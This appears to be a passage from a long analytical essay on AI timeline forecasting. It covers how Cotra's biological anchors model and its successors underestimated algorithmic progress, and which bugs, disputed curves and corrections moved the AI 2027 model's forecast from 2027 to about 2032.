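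Cotra warned that all these numbers were volatile and that she had some incentive to revise too little. She was also unsure how much the changes mattered for decisions. In principle, an earlier date was a reason to move money towards reducing AI risk, but Open Philanthropy's spending in that area was already limited by its ability to find and assess good grants. In practice, she mainly expected to express more urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy.

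### Cotra's forecasts since 2022

Cotra has since given dates for several other milestones, none quite the same as TAI. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, she recalled a panel where the moderator asked who thought that AI able to do everything humans can do would more likely than not arrive by 2030. Seven or eight people raised their hands. Cotra did not, because her timelines were somewhat longer. She said in the interview that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

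In January 2026, Cotra scored her predictions for 2025 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, the reverse of the surprises she had reported in 2022. She had expected the leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue to reach about $17 billion, but it reached about $30.5 billion, though she suspected that the survey's starting figure was too low. She gave a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. She gave a 5% chance to TED-AI by the same date.

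By March, some of these forecasts already looked too low to her. She had predicted that the longest measured 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. But she kept her estimate of the chance of full automation in 2026 at about 10%. Other forecasters had told her in January that this was a bit high, and the new results made it seem about right again. She thought automation was much more likely over the next three to five years than in 2026, because AI still lacked the research judgement of human experts.

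Later in 2026 Cotra replaced the single milestone of full automation with a series of thresholds, because when a milestone may be only a few years off, a different definition can double or triple the forecast time to reach it. In Planned Obsolescence, she explained that AI reaches "adequacy" in a field when it can make some progress without humans, "parity" when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the humans, and "supremacy" when the field would go faster without humans. She expected adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. Her medians were early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in producing and running AI hardware, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

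Parity in AI research is the closest match to the lower bar for TAI that Cotra used in 2022, since she expects it to speed up AI progress massively. On that comparison, her median date became about ten years earlier between 2022 and 2026, as it had between 2020 and 2022. The match is loose, because TAI also requires the faster research to change the rest of the world.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics, debated a more distant milestone: AI that could maintain and expand its own population if every human died. Cotra thought this more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median was 50 years. They disagreed largely about robots. Cotra thought software was robots' main weakness and that AI progress would fix it, while Lee expected hands, durability and repair costs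 to hold robots back for much longer.

In her most recent statement, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published on 6 November 2026, Cotra (2026) wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The threshold requires capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. She based her judgement on a METR investigation that she took no part in. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional projection, not a new median, and a doubling is less than the "manyfold" acceleration that she treated as enough for TAI in 2022.

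## The input that biological anchors got most wrong

Authors can change many inputs to a model without changing the one that affects the forecast date most. After sorting the reasons for a revision, a reader should identify that input and check whether it changed.

In a model like Cotra's, a mistake in a growth rate usually matters more than a mistake in a starting value, because the error compounds every year. Cotra assumed that better algorithms made training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and later estimates put the figure at about 3. Projecting at her rate underestimates efficiency by a factor of 2.3 after one year, 12 after three and more than 4,000 after ten. In 2022 she corrected a nearly tenfold error in a starting value but did not remeasure this rate.

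In February 2026, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report in a post on Astral Codex Ten to work out why its date now looked about 20 years too late. He concluded that Cotra had been right about most things but badly wrong about algorithmic progress. His figures come from a 2025 report card in which John Crox used Epoch AI's more recent data to assess a successor to Cotra's model. On those figures, the physical computation in the largest training runs grew by a factor of 3.6 each year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, so effective compute grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year.

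### How Cotra estimated algorithmic progress

Cotra had warned readers that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." She had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model.

Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown. They took six leading image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019, trained each one until it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the best network of 2012, and recorded the computation this took. The 2019 network needed about 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet. Across the six networks, the computation needed fell by half about every 16 months, which means training became 1.7 times as efficient each year.

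Cotra also knew of a similar trend in software for solving optimisation problems, where running time on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. A 2013 survey by Grace covered six fields, mostly outside machine learning. Cotra relied on a colleague's summary of the survey, which put the halving time between 13 and 36 months, and did not examine the survey itself in detail.

She then assumed slower progress than most of this evidence suggested. Researchers could aim directly at narrow tests such as image recognition, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. For these reasons she chose a halving time of roughly two to three years. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and that some readers would want to adjust the other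 way.

Cotra expected algorithmic progress to be slower on a harder, broader goal than on image recognition, but it turned out to be faster. Alexander explains that the measured speed of progress can differ tenfold between an easy task and a hard one. On an easy task, researchers have already found most of the savings.

A commenter on Alexander's review pointed out that Hernandez and Brown had also measured several other tasks, most of them harder, and had found that the computation needed halved every six months at the slowest and every 25 days at the fastest. Even halving every six months means a fourfold gain each year. Cotra could not have taken the fastest rate at face value, since it implies a gain of about 25,000-fold in a year, which no field sustains. But the measurements were a good reason to use a wide range that included a threefold yearly gain.

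Epoch AI's figure of 3 is uncertain too. Crox notes that it rests on limited data, combines different tests, and cannot separate better algorithms from better training data.

### Crossing twelve orders of magnitude

A simplified calculation shows how much each growth rate matters. Alexander estimates that training GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, and that Cotra's target is about twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, reaching the target takes 12 ÷ log₁₀(*g*) years.

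| Assumptions | Physical compute, yearly growth | Algorithms, yearly gain | Effective compute, yearly growth | Years needed | Arrival, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates after 2025 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 30 | 2050 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.7 | 16 | 2036 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3.0 | 10.7 | 11.7 | about 2032 |

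Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, which would make the crossing take 21.6 years. That looks like a slip, because 3.6 is Epoch AI's figure for physical compute alone. Cotra's assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms multiply to a growth factor of about 2.5 a year, and Crox gives the same figure for the successor model.

A tenfold error in the starting value adds or removes one of the twelve steps, which shifts the forecast by 2.5 years at Cotra's growth rate, or by 1.8 years if growth is 3.6 times a year. Correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone shifts it by about 14 years.

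The table also weakens Alexander's verdict that a single input caused the error, because correcting physical compute alone shifts the forecast by 12 years. In Cotra's defence, the growth rate of 1.9 applies only after 2025. For 2025, she assumed a billion-dollar training run and 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which makes 4 × 10^26 FLOP. One commenter credited her with predicting the size of that year's largest run almost exactly. Her mistake was to expect spending to grow much more slowly from then on. Chip supply shows little sign of slowing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of the Google-designed AI chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although one quarter at one supplier is weak evidence.

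The sum leaves out a good deal:

- Cotra's spending rose quickly before 2025 and stopped rising much later, when it reached its ceiling. A single growth rate misses both, and the two omissions pull in opposite directions, so it is partly luck that the first row gives exactly 2050.
- The sum treats Cotra's very uncertain target as one known number.
- AI may speed up the research that makes AI better.
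- Recent growth may not last. Over 11.7 years at 3.6 times a year, physical compute would grow about three-million-fold. Crox thought spending could keep its pace only until around 2030, when the next data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

Readers could have done a calculation like this in 2020, and some came close. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model depended on one or two inputs, and complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things". He thought the main input was the falling price of computation, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had entered algorithmic progress and the fall in prices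 as fixed values instead of ranges. This made the forecast too confident, and Alexander notes that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving by today's typical median date.

Alexander missed the problem in his own 2022 test because he changed several inputs at once, in opposite directions. To find the input that matters most, a reader has to change one input at a time, by as much as it could plausibly be wrong.

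### Davidson's model and what Crox changed

In 2023, Tom Davidson at Open Philanthropy produced the successor model that Crox graded. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson kept Cotra's method of estimating the computation that training would need and added the effect of AI automating AI research.

Davidson explains the addition in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. Long before AI can do every cognitive task, it will be able to do some of them, including some chip and algorithm design. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, and he interpolated between those two points. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more research tasks, the added research improves chips and algorithms, and effective compute grows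 faster still. The abstract on Open Philanthropy's website presents the model mainly as a way to estimate how long the step from 20% to 100% would take.

The feedback also brought the arrival date forward, but accounts of the original date differ. Alexander writes that the median moved from 2053 to 2043, while Crox says the original model's date was about 2040. Crox used the interactive version, which shows one scenario for each set of inputs, so his date may come from a single run and Alexander's from many.

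Automated research does not explain why Cotra's date was so late. The unexpectedly fast growth came between 2020 and 2025, when AI was contributing little to research. Even in February 2026, Alexander wrote that the effect had barely begun.

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Those numbers were only part of the reason, because Crox's own account shows that he also lowered the model's estimate of the computation needed to train AGI.

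| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then built scenarios in which growth in compute and algorithms continued, slowed somewhat or slowed sharply. The scenarios' dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from research effort, with each doubling of effort producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To get a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, Crox had effort grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. This shifted the forecast by five or six years, much less than in the simple sum, probably partly because Davidson's model already has progress speeding up as AI takes over research. Crox also chose cautious settings.

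Crox lowered the training requirement because of what AI could already do. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with a central figure of 2.5%, and that they had taken about 10^27 effective FLOP to train. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so full automation would need about 2 × 10^32, far below Davidson's original 10^36. Crox acknowledged that the 2.5% was hard to base on data and that this change was more debatable than the other. This change alone moved the date eight years earlier.

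The recalculation therefore only partly supports the view that Cotra's framework needed only one correction. With better growth rates alone, the successor model gives late 2034, which is far closer to current forecasts than 2050 is. The rest of the shift to 2030 comes from replacing the estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which the biological anchors were meant to supply.

### One bad input or a bad method

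Alexander thinks the framework held up. Most of the improvement in AI since 2020 came from more computation, and better algorithms roughly multiplied its effect. He also thinks the strange anchors did little harm. The highest and lowest roughly cancel, and using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the date. He finds the episode encouraging for forecasters because correcting one or two numbers would have produced a remarkably good forecast six years in advance.

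Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, had argued that Cotra's forecasting method was unsound. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected a change in AI methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing AI methods were going to take until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones before then. AI would therefore arrive sooner than Cotra predicted, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something else replaced it. A defender of Cotra's report objected that the report had discussed new paradigms and did not depend on deep learning remaining the method.

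Alexander credited Yudkowsky with expecting an earlier date but observed that no new paradigm had appeared. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never required one, and that an improvement within deep learning would be enough if it reduced the computation needed faster than the halving every two years or so that Cotra assumed. He had in mind techniques that became important around 2024: rewarding models for chains of reasoning that reach correct answers, and letting them use more computation while answering a question. Alexander made small edits to his post in response.

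The two men disagree less on this point than they seem to, since both blame the assumption that methods would improve slowly. Cotra's framework can account for a technique that reduces the computation needed for training, because that is what she meant by algorithmic progress. It accounts less easily for extra computation when a model is used, which improves performance without reducing the computation needed for training. Another reader thought this effect was too small to matter much, because the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people.

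A long 2026 reply to Alexander takes Yudkowsky's side and concentrates on the anchors. Its author accepts that a chain of rough guesses can work. Multiplying five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, typically gives an answer that is off by a factor of about five, because the errors partly cancel. But this works only if every guess is roughly right, and the author sees no reason to think the anchors are. More than 90% of the evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nerve cells have no obvious bearing on the computation needed to produce a human mind. The author compares Cotra to an economist whose forecast includes a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all work and a 10% chance that aliens hand over their technology. Even if those two extremes cancelled, nobody would trust the other 80% of the forecast.

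The comparison is unfair to Cotra, who gave the evolution anchor only a 10% weight. But the author is right that two extremes cancelling out is not evidence for the estimate in the middle, which also relies on some loose guesses. To decide how efficient AI is relative to a brain, Cotra matched AI systems with animals of similar computing power. In his earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described her comparing a program that plays the video game StarCraft with a honeybee and finding them about equally impressive, though he had no idea what that meant. She settled on AI being ten times less efficient than nature, so that matching a brain takes 10^16 FLOP per second. If that factor were 100 or 1 instead, the date would move by about two and a half years.

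Alexander's argument against the shortest horizon also fails. He rules it out because METR has found that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, but METR's time horizon is a different quantity from Cotra's effective horizon length. A language model that learns by predicting text one small piece at a time can still do work that takes a person hours, so METR's results do not show that Cotra's short horizon was wrong.

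The reply also says that Cotra got the computation needed for AGI seriously wrong, but it is too early to know whether she did. If effective compute has grown by a factor of 10.7 a year since 2020, it has covered only about half of the twelve orders of magnitude. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s, Cotra's central requirement will look about right, but if it arrives in 2027, that requirement will have been tens of thousands of times too high, and her estimate of algorithmic progress will not have been her only large error. Yudkowsky's forecast has done better so far, but it was easier to get right because he predicted only that the date would be earlier than Cotra's.

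### Whether social pressure set the date

A commenter on Alexander's review suggested instead that ideas about what sounded reasonable may have largely determined the answer in advance. If Cotra had started with the correct figure for algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted other inputs until the date seemed reasonable again. The commenter was describing ordinary motivated reasoning and did not accuse her of dishonesty.

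The commenter cited Cotra's 2022 update as evidence. Cotra had attributed most of the update to further thought and conversation, and the commenter saw no clear reason why further thought should have moved her in the same direction as opinion around her. But the commenter acknowledged that Cotra published the update before ChatGPT came out and before opinion shifted most.

Alexander took this suspicion seriously in 2022, but says he believed it less after looking into the details. Cotra had very little research on algorithmic progress to draw on, so she could not easily have chosen a different number. He argued that even if she had adjusted the Hernandez and Brown figure upwards, her date would still have been far too late.

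The simplified calculation partly supports him. With the unadjusted 16-month halving time, algorithms improve by a factor of 1.7 a year and the date is about 2044, so Cotra's downward adjustment accounts for only about six of the missing years. But she had more options than he allows. With the six-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found on one of their other tasks, the date is about 2034. The commenter also pointed to the other changes in the 2022 update, most of which she could have made in 2020.

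None of this shows that social pressure affected Cotra's choices, and the commenter admitted that the idea was very hard to disprove. Her warning about algorithmic progress is some evidence against the idea, because she pointed readers to the weakest input and invited them to change it. At least one reader put different values into her model and got a date around 2030.

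## The errors and the rebuilt model behind AI 2027's later dates

Critics found mistakes in AI 2027's timeline model within weeks, whereas it took about five years of data to show how far off Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress was. Critics found the mistakes quickly because the authors had published their code and offered to pay for useful criticism. The authors paid $500 each to Peter Johnson and to titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist.

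The time-horizon version of the model released in April 2025 gave a median of August 2027 for the superhuman coder (SC), using Lifland's inputs. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, that median moved to November 2029 after the authors addressed the faults that Johnson and titotal had found, plus a few smaller ones they had found on their own. At the end of December 2025, the authors replaced the whole model, and the median moved to about 2032.

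### The update of May 2025

The first correction appears in a note that Lifland added to his and Jurkovic's supplement. He dated the note 7 May, about five weeks after publication, and credited Johnson with suggesting or inspiring every change in it.

| Version of the model | Median, April | Median, May | 80% range, April | 80% range, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | August 2027 | February 2029 | October 2025 to 2039 | April 2026 to 2052 |
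| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 | March 2030 | December 2025 to after 2050 | February 2026 to 2095 |

The most likely year moved less than the medians. It went from 2026 to 2027 in the time-horizon version and stayed at 2027 in the other, though 2028 was now about equally likely.

Most of the delay came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. In the April model, AI that doubled the speed of software research would double the growth rate of software efficiency for as long as the speedup lasted. In the May version, each doubling of total research effort produces the same amount of progress, so each gain takes more work than the last.

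Suppose that research effort grows by half every year, and that AI suddenly doubles it. At first, efficiency improves twice as fast. But the stock of past research also starts growing faster, and each doubling of that stock takes more effort than the last. After one year, efficiency is improving only 1.5 times as fast as it would have without AI's help, and after three years, less than 1.2 times as fast. The April model would have kept it at twice as fast throughout. Lifland estimated that this change alone moved the median 13 months later in the time-horizon version and 8 months later in "benchmarks and gaps".

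Another change made superexponential growth more likely at longer time horizons, whereas the model had previously set at the start of each run whether growth would be superexponential. This moved the forecast five months later in the time-horizon version and one month earlier in the other. The remaining changes had smaller effects, some in each direction. Lifland estimated each effect from 5,000 simulations, so the estimates are accurate only to a month or two and don't add up exactly to the totals of 18 and 15 months.

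The new results did not appear on the AI 2027 site until June, and the authors did not announce them. Lifland later apologised for having updated the forecast "quietly". The forecast moved to 2029 and 2030 because of changes Lifland had made in response to Johnson, not because of the critique that made the model's faults widely known, which came out later that month.

### The curve that reaches infinity

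On 19 June, titotal (2025) published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. After rerunning the April code and examining it in detail, titotal argued that both the model's basic structure and its numbers were bad, and focused mainly on the superexponential curve.

The authors had described this curve only in words. From their description titotal derived an equation:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt ÷ T₀)^(ln 2 ÷ ln(1 − α))

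Here H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens. With the April values of 15 minutes, 4.5 months and 10%, this becomes:

H(t) = 15 minutes × (1 − t ÷ 45)^−6.6

where t is in months. After 30 months the horizon is about two months of work, and after 40 months it is about 240 years. At 45 months the bracket is zero and the horizon is infinite. Asked for the horizon in 2030, the equation returns a complex number.

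The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on T₀ and α. Even if the starting horizon were one nanosecond and an SC required a horizon of a trillion years, the curve would still reach that level before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had already run a similar test on the full simulation, changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. SC was still most likely to arrive in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

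The authors replied in December that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time. They argued that doublings get easier because AI has become more capable, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier point on the same curve, where doublings take longer. This answers the nanosecond example, but only by adding a rule that the April code did not contain. The code allowed users to change the starting horizon and leave the other inputs alone, and anyone who did so would have got a meaningless forecast.

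The choice of 10% was harder to defend. Every run of the April model used exactly 10%, though few inputs affect the date more, and the authors gave little reason for the figure. Lifland replaced it with a range in the May update.

### Whether the curve had any support

In the April supplement, the authors gave four reasons to expect superexponential growth, and titotal disputed all of them.

One argument was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and the authors thought that allowing for this would bend the trend further upwards. But if the delay before release has shrunk, recent models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. Lifland accepted this and removed the argument.

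Another argument was that people seem to find it easier to go from one-month tasks to two-month tasks than from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted that this would hold for language models, since they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than long ones. The authors also pointed to METR's finding that the doubling time had fallen from about seven months over 2019–2025 to about three and a half months since 2024. The faster doubling could equally be a temporary boost or a new, faster exponential trend.

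The last argument was that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. In April the authors raised this but would not commit to it, because even a very capable AI might fail more often as tasks get longer.

To show how little METR's data constrain the forecast, titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one had reached an infinite time horizon while the other was still at a few months. titotal then drew six curves, each defensible depending on which data points one trusts, and read off when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required for an SC.

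| Assumption about time horizons | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 doubling time continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up slowly | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run doubling time continues | 2031 | 2035 |
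| Growth levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these, and chose the ten-hour ceiling arbitrarily. The authors liked this part of the critique and said it would have fitted well on their own blog. They agreed that past data could not settle the shape of the curve. But they concluded from this that forecasters have to rely on conceptual arguments, whereas titotal concluded that nobody should build a detailed model on so little evidence. METR had 11 data points, and by titotal's count even the simpler version of the model had about nine parameters.

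By December the authors had become more confident in superexponential growth. They wrote that their earlier thinking had been underdeveloped and that they should have given it more than Lifland's original 45%. They now relied mainly on the argument about infinite horizons, which assumes the AI gets as much time for each task as people take to do it. An AI that is better than people at planning and at noticing its own mistakes might then succeed at least 80% of the time on tasks of every length. If building such an AI takes only a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point on the way.

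The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, and the date depends on that. Lifland tried to estimate the bend by judging how hard different doublings would be, without first working out what his answers implied. When he compared going from one to four hours with going from one to four weeks, his answers implied that each doubling takes 7% less effective compute than the last. His comparison of weeks with years implied 30% less. He kept the same type of curve for the new model and chose 8%, partly because 30% fitted the past badly.

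In the new model with Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the doubling time is also reduced to the roughly four months seen in recent data, the date is 2030. The authors have kept the superexponential curve, the assumption titotal criticised most, and it shifts the date by about as much as the entire 2025 revision did.

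### The bug in the speedup formula

Of the faults exposed by titotal's work, the one that changed the dates most was elsewhere in the code. The model allowed for AI speeding up AI research before the SC arrived. Research started at about 1.1 times its speed without AI and rose to 8.5 times at the SC, by Lifland's median estimate. The code had to fill in the values between.

Lifland meant to apply the formula to the extra speed only. That is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end, so halfway to the SC it is the geometric mean of the two:

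- Intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87
- As coded: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06

The code took the geometric mean of the full speed multipliers without first subtracting the 1 that represents research without AI. So at the halfway point, AI made research about three times as fast in the model, when Lifland had intended a little under twice as fast. Fixing this moved the median nine months later.

titotal noticed that something was wrong by running the formula backwards. It implied that AI progress was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic had estimated in the same supplement that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. Further back, the research speed fell below 1, which would mean that AI had been slowing research down before anyone used it. titotal thought that the authors had chosen a bad formula and had not seen what it implied about the past. In fact the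 code did not match what Lifland had intended.

Lifland had not looked closely at this part of the critique when he first replied in June. He listed it among the remaining disagreements and wrote that the effect of automation seemed reasonable to him. The December response calls the problem a simple bug that the authors should have caught, and Lifland took responsibility for it. Checking the model against the past would have exposed the bug, but the authors had not done this before publication.

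In "benchmarks and gaps", titotal found that the code did not match the explanation. The authors had fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tests, to estimate when AI would reach the level of the best human, but the simulation never used the result. Instead, each forecaster supplied a range of dates directly, and Jurkovic's most likely date fell outside the fitted curve's 80% range.

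titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after learning that the ranges were in the supplement. The authors said that the fitted curve had informed their judgement, but they agreed that they should have explained this more clearly. They also largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It was left over from an earlier draft, and they dropped it from the new model.

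### The graph that did not come from the model

The AI 2027 site also had a graph of METR's time-horizon measurements, with a curve rising steeply through them towards an SC in early 2027. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of it with results from newer OpenAI models, which fell close to the curve. Alexander presented this as support for one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo called the new data consistent with the prediction but said it was much too early to tell.

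The timeline model did not produce the curve. According to the curve's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The original version also left out the two oldest measurements, which fitted the curve less well. It showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon of 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15.

Lifland explained that he had drawn a simplified curve that reached the SC at about the right time but left out AI's effect on research. He had meant to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication. After titotal asked about it, he plotted simulated runs in which the SC arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario. The published curve lay at the edge of these runs.

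Months later the authors found that the curve did not match its caption. Because of a coding error, the 15% had been applied to each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon instead of each doubling of the horizon. They apologised, corrected the explanation on the site and added real model runs to a revised graph.

They also argued that the mistake had made their case look weaker than it was. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical model run that reached an SC in March 2027. New results that fell on the curve were therefore above the typical run, which would have been stronger evidence for early dates.

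That is true of the new results, but readers were also judging the model by how well the curve fitted the older ones. The April model's superexponential runs fitted those badly because of the speedup bug, so readers who trusted the model in June 2025 because of the graph were relying on a fit it did not have. Fixing the bug improved the fit a good deal, which the authors attributed largely to luck.

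### What the authors conceded in June

Lifland replied to titotal on the day the critique appeared, speaking for himself and Kokotajlo. He listed three mistakes: the unrepresentative graph, the argument about release delays, and a RE-Bench forecast that fit poorly with the time-horizon forecast. He also promised to clarify several points, including that the curve labelled "exponential" still rises faster than exponentially once AI starts speeding up research.

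He denied that any of this overturned the main conclusion that an SC by 2027 was a serious possibility. The updated models still gave it a chance of about 25% to 40% by the end of 2027. He first added that the critique was not strong enough to move the group's overall median significantly, but later edited this to say that a significant move was plausible. In July he moved his own median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

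The main conclusion survived partly because it was modest. In the time-horizon version, the changes together cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, which is still a serious possibility. The 30% also depends on the disputed curve. Lifland wrote in June that the chance would be much lower, though still above 10%, for someone confident that growth is not superexponential apart from AI's help with research.

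Lifland and titotal also disagreed about what a model like this is good for. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on it and recommended plans that would work across a very wide range of outcomes. Lifland answered that many decisions involve a guess about dates anyway. Someone who starts law school is betting that AI will not soon make the degree worthless, even if they never estimate a date. He thought that a flawed model combined with intuition was better than intuition alone, and that AI 2027's model was still the best available.

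Some commenters under titotal's post rejected that standard. One argued that a model can be worse than no model, citing an influential economics paper on government debt that politicians had used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. Lifland's answer works for readers who already treat the output as one rough guess among several, but less well for those who took the graphs and appendices as a sign of rigour. In December the authors added a disclaimer to the supplement that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

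### The December 2025 model

The authors published the new model on 30 December. According to AI Futures Project, it covers the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence in three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it acquires "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI that has replaced all human researchers keeps improving itself. The simulation starts in 2012, so the authors can compare its early years with what happened.

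To explain the later dates, they compared the new model with the time-horizon version of April 2025, the simpler of the two old versions. With every input at its median, the old version gave an SC date of January 2027 under superexponential growth and September 2028 under exponential growth. The new model gave December 2031. They chose to explain the gap of about five years between the new date and the superexponential one, because the new model's median inputs also produce superexponential growth.

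They divided the five years as follows:

- New estimates for inputs, mostly those governing the growth of time horizons, added about one year.
- A weaker effect of AI on AI research before the SC arrives added about two years.
- Slower expected growth in the leading company's computing power and research staff added about one year.
- Counting computing power for experiments as an input added about one year.

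The two-year item includes diminishing returns, which the old version ignored, and less help from AI on the way to the SC. The authors attribute about half of the reduction in AI help to the interpolation bug. The rest is because the method they had intended to use was also more optimistic than the new model.

The authors measured the five-year delay from the April version, so it includes changes they had already published. The May update had delayed the median by 18 months, mainly by accounting for diminishing returns. A reader who had followed the corrections on the site would have started from February 2029 and seen a delay of about three and a half years. Allowing for the bug as well reduces the delay to a little under three years.

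The new model also typically takes longer to get from the SC to superintelligence. In the old model, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress accelerated sharply. In the new one, improvements in research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the last in the median case, although doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. More computing power and better coding also speed up progress, but usually not enough to match the old model.

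### How much of the delay was correction

The share of the five-year shift that came from fixing mistakes can be estimated only roughly. If a correction is strictly a change that makes the code do what its authors intended, only the fix to the interpolation bug counts, and it accounts for nine months. A looser definition also counts the addition of diminishing returns and computing power for experiments, which the old model should have included.

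The authors did not divide the two-year item any further. If the bug accounts for nine months, and that is half of the effect of the reduction in AI's help, then the less optimistic method accounts for another nine months and diminishing returns for the remaining six.

| Part of the delay | Months | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New estimates for inputs | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Interpolation bug | 9 | 9 | 9 |
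| Less optimistic method of interpolation | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns to research | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Computing power for experiments | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 60 | 9 (15%) | 27 (45%) |

The six months for diminishing returns is probably the least reliable figure, since in May Lifland had measured the effect at 13 months. The effects depend on one another, because fixing the bug makes AI speed up research less, which leaves less speedup for diminishing returns to reduce. Using 13 months instead of six raises the loose share to a little over half.

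The authors describe only the changes involving the bug and diminishing returns as repairs, and these account for about a quarter of the delay. They present the inclusion of computing power for experiments as an addition to the model and do not call its absence a mistake.

New evidence accounts for even less of the shift than error correction does, even when correction is defined loosely. Of the year that came from new estimates, the authors attribute 0.6 years, or 12% of the total shift, to 80% time horizons growing more slowly than they had expected. They also noted that this figure leaves out a strong result in the other direction, Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon.

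The evidence for slower growth was also thin. The main new measurement the authors cited in their December response was GPT-5's 80% horizon of 26 minutes, in August 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon had been 15 minutes, so the doubling time is about seven months if counted from that model's release in February, or a little over five if counted from 1 April, when the simulation started. The authors give about four months for the second figure, but they seem to have counted the interval a month short. Lifland had moved his median for the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6.

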